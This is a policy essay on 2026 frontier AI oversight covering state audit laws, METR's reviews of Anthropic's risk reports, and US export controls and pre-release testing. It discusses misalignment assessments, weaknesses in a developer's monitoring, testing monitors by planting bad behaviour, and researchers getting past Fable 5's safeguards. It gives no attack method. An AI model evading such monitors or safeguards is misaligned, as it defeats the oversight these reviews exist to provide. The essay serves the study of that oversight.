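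Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will have grown about twelvefold by the time this requirement takes effect.

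Under the Illinois law, the auditor mainly checks whether a company has published its framework and followed it, so a company with a weak framework could pass. ARI distinguishes checking compliance in this way from checking whether the framework itself is adequate. It would let private auditors share the work of checking compliance but reserve judgements of adequacy for government, since deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political judgement.

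Employees can also reveal false claims at little expense. California and Illinois protect staff who report serious dangers or violations, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer with other duties who notices a serious danger might not be protected.

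### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, in February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, which rated the risk as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

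An argument that relies on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. Anthropic will have to replace it with evidence about the models' behaviour or about its own controls, and METR found both kinds of evidence less convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods produce a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 7%. Readers can't tell how reassuring the rating is unless they know how often the methods miss a high risk.

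Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but even a careful reader of the public version would have been too reassured. Outside reviewers are useful partly because they can correct this impression without publishing the withheld material.

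METR called this review relatively lightweight because it drew only on the internal version of the report. METR's next review went deeper. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team.

With this better access, METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without the review, outsiders could not have learned that informed people disagreed about this.

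Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the deeper review, Anthropic gave up its veto but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for assessing automated research. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended on them. That right is worth including in every audit contract because readers then know when they are relying on the auditor's word.

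### Does disclosure become paperwork?

A company can comply with a disclosure law without becoming any safer. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches thresholds and safeguards, but sets no minimum standard for either. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in 2025, the highest score was 35%.

The law may even discourage companies from making precise commitments. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise to test "as appropriate" rather than to finish a test within 20 days.

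Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in their Carnegie report that officials' early choices in applying the law, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort through incident information, will shape California's approach for years. They also want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. If California required dates, numbers and named tests, an auditor or a competitor could check whether a company had kept its word.

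This answers only part of the objection. Guidance can make vague frameworks more precise, but SB 53 gives officials no general power to demand better safeguards, and only the legislature could broaden its narrow definition of an incident.

Anthropic's reports suggest that disclosure can still achieve something in the meantime. The company admitted to a gap in its classifiers and lowered its own safety assessment, and METR could criticise its argument because it was written down. But Anthropic writes these reports voluntarily, and a company that wanted to reveal as little as possible could satisfy the state laws with much less.

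There is also less paperwork than the number of laws suggests, because the three states ask for nearly the same framework and one system card can satisfy all of them. A company would have to send incident reports to separate offices in each state, including two in Illinois, but if it met the 72-hour deadline everywhere, it would also meet California's deadline.

### Can auditors be independent?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

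METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in all three published reviews, which is some evidence against the first charge, since a captured auditor would be unlikely to do so. Friendship could still affect which questions reviewers ask or how harshly they word their answers, and outsiders would have trouble detecting that.

To prevent such conflicts, Anthropic's policy bars reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' managers from having a financial interest in the company. Reviewers and their managers also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The rules don't cover ordinary friendships, which are common in a small field. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

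People also move between the two sides. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Someone who hopes to work for a company next year may hesitate to criticise it now, though these moves don't discredit the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction. A long wait would shrink an already small pool of experts, so six months or a year may be a reasonable compromise.

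The objection about staffing is stronger. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for security incidents. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would get through 720,000, or about 0.15% of that total. Auditors therefore can't repeat a developer's monitoring by hand, but they can test it, for example by planting examples of bad behaviour and counting how many the company's monitors find.

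An auditor that a developer chooses and pays also depends on that developer, because it may worry about losing the contract. ARI would collect fees from developers and pass them to auditors through a fund run by the regulator. It would also rotate auditors and limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one developer. The limit has to suit a very small market. An auditor that earned all its income equally from five developers would get 20% from each, so a 10% limit would force it to find other work.

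Once enough accredited auditors exist, ARI would have each developer choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government assign a second. If their findings differed markedly, this would prompt a review. The arrangement should discourage developers from seeking out lenient auditors, though it roughly doubles the cost.

None of these rules gives an auditor authority. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated research. An outside opinion would be most useful before Anthropic reaches that conclusion. METR's finding about the early warning threshold came from access that the company granted voluntarily, and a less willing developer could have refused.

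## Government testing before release and the power to hold a model back

A government can make the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR compulsory, and it can also stop a release.

The lightest arrangement is voluntary testing, in which a developer agrees to share its model when officials ask. The US government has such agreements with several companies, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Under mandatory testing, a developer has to submit its model but can release it whatever the testers find. A fixed waiting period also delays the release so that testers can finish and defenders can fix software. The strongest power lets officials block a release or withdraw a model already in use. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

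Officials should need much stronger evidence to block a model than to require more testing, because their mistakes do more harm when they use stronger powers. Suppose developers release 40 frontier models in a year, one of them is too dangerous to release, and a government test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average, the test would flag about four safe models for every dangerous one it caught. Delaying those safe models for another week of testing would do little harm, but banning them indefinitely would do a great deal.

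### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities and to choose a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

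The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building would be covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. Under the order's wording, this review comes earlier than the 30 days before public release that news reports often describe. If officials took 30 days and the trusted partners then had the model for another 30, the public would wait 60 days. The order sets no length for the partners' stage and doesn't specify what happens if officials find a problem or run out of time.

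An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The final text states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow in that the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

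The licensing clause limits only what agencies can do under that section of the order. They keep their powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government several times beforehand and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At 1 pm the next day, according to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that they did not describe.

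The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not affect the company's other models. The legal definition of a foreign national exempts lawful residents of the United States but includes organisations incorporated abroad, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access to both models for everyone.

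The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to apply for an export licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports.

The legal basis was unusual. Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had consistently held that using software remotely is not an export, and that companies had relied on three of its published opinions, the oldest from 2009.

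Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the department's rules still don't treat giving a foreigner the program as an export of the source code. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

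The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign staff work with it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, the Commerce Department ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

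By then, Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. It had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for government research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

### OpenAI's limited preview

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model family, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

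OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest model in the family, was below its Critical threshold for cyber abilities. But Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which may explain the government's interest. An administration official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

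CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

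The White House denied that it had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios. But eight days earlier, when the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Lutnick had written that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

### The unpublished framework

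On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not release the contents. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a meeting the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

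During the government's review, a developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. These restrictions are a heavier burden than delaying a public release, because the developer's researchers would also have to wait to use the model in their own work. But the restrictions also offer some protection against accidents and theft inside the company, which a delay alone does not.

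Trump's AI framework excludes open models, even though they are the hardest to withdraw once released. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer argues that a voluntary American scheme was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is right, but the government could still have invited American developers to submit their open models for testing before publishing them.

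The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, even though OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks before the August meeting. On 9 October, a new presidential task force said that developers must report security incidents. The framework was still unpublished four days later, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### Were the restrictions proportionate?

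A proportionate restriction has a stated test, goes no further than necessary, ends at a known time and gives the developer a way to challenge it. The next table compares the three cases.

| | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | None | None | None, and the cyber threshold is classified |
| Who could use the model | At first nobody, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 | A small group of partners | Government testers and a few staff, then trusted partners |
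| Time limit | None (lasted 18 days) | None (lasted 13 days) | Up to 30 days for the government's review |
| Way to challenge the decision | A licence application or a lawsuit | OpenAI could in principle refuse | None reported |

The administration blamed Anthropic for the controls. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the government's concerns seriously, even though officials had made clear that this release would be the first test of the new order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic disputed this, saying the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Kessler also confirmed that other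 departments had not reviewed it, and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

A pause of two or three days might have been proportionate, even though Anthropic later found that much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Officials who hear on a Thursday night that researchers have got past the filters on one of the world's strongest hacking models can't know by Friday how serious the problem is, and a short pause is easy to reverse.

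Eighteen days is much harder to justify, because lighter options were available. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to a weaker model while it built the new classifier, without affecting people who used Fable 5 for writing or accounting. A ban based on nationality also didn't match the danger, because it would have let an American criminal keep using the model but not a hospital's security team in Canada. The case for including Mythos 5 was weaker still, because its vetted users already had the abilities that Amazon's technique was supposed to unlock.

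Outsiders also had no way to tell what would end the ban. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what the criteria were, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The request to OpenAI was closer to proportionate because it came before customers depended on the model, let some defenders use it and ended within two weeks. But OpenAI agreed only two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models offline, so it could hardly have felt free to refuse.

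Critics argue that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the president has taken control of release standards, early access and release dates without authority from Congress. It gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly lets only one political party use a new model before an election. The White House responds that the timing and scope of releases are entirely up to the companies. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path.

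The critics are largely right about the pressure. In some ways the system is worse than licensing, because licence applicants usually know what they have to prove and can appeal. So far, though, the system has had only a modest effect on releases. Both companies' models reached the public within three weeks of the restrictions, and new models kept coming quickly in the autumn.

### Britain loses its early access

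AISI depends on developers' goodwill to test models before release. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this had never happened before with a major model. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the summer's incidents, but the pause can't fully explain the decision if comparable American organisations got access, as the newspaper reported.

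Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The policy must have been fairly new or loosely applied, because AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

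The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI therefore lost early access and regained permission for it within six weeks, and Britain had little control over either decision.

AISI can still test a model after release, but any weakness it finds is already available to attackers. Losing a second tester also makes it more likely that a serious flaw will be missed. If two institutes each have an independent 60% chance of finding a flaw, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them will find it.

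Britain could pass a law requiring early access, but a company might then release its models late in Britain, or not at all. The US government could also forbid American companies to comply. An agreement between the two governments to test in the same weeks and share results would probably be more reliable. AISI and CAISI already worked together on Kimi K3 in July.

### Proposals for binding rules

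Anthropic responded to the June order by asking for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases and set out the process for doing so. It wants that process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts, with the same rules for every frontier developer.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

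The more a much stronger model would speed up a company's AI research, the more progress the company would lose if the law made it wait before using the model internally. Over a 90-day wait, it would lose the equivalent of 18 days of ordinary progress if the model would make its research 20% faster, 90 days if the model would double the pace, and 360 days if it would make research five times as fast. The burden therefore grows with the danger the rule is meant to control, which makes the rule more proportionate than a fixed delay on every public release. The law would still have to define "much stronger", and inspectors would have to check that staff weren't using the model early.

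Microsoft has called for mandatory testing, a lighter measure. Developers could not opt out, but officials who found a serious danger would need some other power to act on it. OpenAI's statements in the summer were mainly about procedure. It accepted a temporary restriction while it worked with the government on a "repeatable process" for future releases.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) sets out what a government review before release should contain. The government would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, even if the tests stayed secret. Export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long worked this way. Each review would have a time limit and end in a decision with written reasons, and the developer could appeal the decision to another authority. If time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked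 a specific legal power to stop it.

Allowing release by default when the review period ends pressures officials to finish on time, but a developer could exploit the rule by handing over information slowly. The period should therefore start only when testers have everything they initially requested.

Despite its criticism, the Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Congress could combine these ideas by allowing officials to hold a model for three days on a written finding of danger, and for up to 30 days if an independent panel agreed. The panel would also consider whether restricting one ability would be enough. Under this law, the government could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June, but to extend the hold past 15 June it would have had to show the panel Amazon's evidence and explain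 why a better filter wouldn't be enough.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Large companies can afford lawyers and testing staff, so expensive rules may protect them from smaller rivals even if the rules do little for safety.

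The August framework partly supports this worry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), while companies that weren't invited to the August meeting couldn't read the finished framework. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A small company can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, and customers may prefer a supplier that has seen them.

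The charge is less convincing against Amodei's waiting period. A wait that applies only to a much stronger model would mainly burden the leading company. If that company were three months ahead, a 90-day wait could erase much of its lead, especially if its rivals' models were too weak to trigger the rule. Mandatory testing is more likely to favour large companies, unless lawmakers exempt developers well below the frontier.

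Companies and their allies can also use their influence to weaken rules. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, Sacks dropped his opposition to the June order only after the White House cut the review from 90 days to 30.

Private negotiation probably carries the greatest risk of capture. When officials choose trusted partners without published criteria, as they did in the summer, a company with good connections can ask for a place on the list and nobody else can tell whether it deserved one. De Mooy put the number of organisations with this kind of access at roughly 100 in August. Published criteria would give a rejected applicant a basis for appeal, though they wouldn't remove the influence of large companies.

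### Fast releases and scarce expertise

Developers now release models so often that officials who reviewed each one for 30 days would be testing several at once. They would also need to replace their benchmark often, since a test like ExploitBench can become too easy within months. A government could use quick measures of progress to choose which models need a full review, and let small updates through after a few days.

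Even a thorough review before release misses problems that appear later. The US government and AISI both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Amazon still found its technique within two days. A waiting period is therefore a poor substitute for a well-designed power to act after release, when millions of people are trying things the testers didn't think of.

Few people are available to do this work. CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026, which would pay for 25 specialists at $400,000 each and leave nothing for computing. The British government has put £360 million into AISI, although that figure may cover several years. The Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration has cut a third of the staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for setting up the new tests.

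Companies can fill part of the gap by lending staff and computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done or promised to do. This speeds up testing, but officials then rely on the company they are judging to interpret the results. The Congressional Research Service adds that storing sensitive details about models on government systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

A government with so few experts would do better to examine a few of the strongest models carefully than to license every release. It should also publish enough for outsiders to judge its work. If officials blocked a model based on an unpublished test, other scientists couldn't check whether the test was any good. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments days after the June order, although the joint report on Kimi K3 appeared in July.
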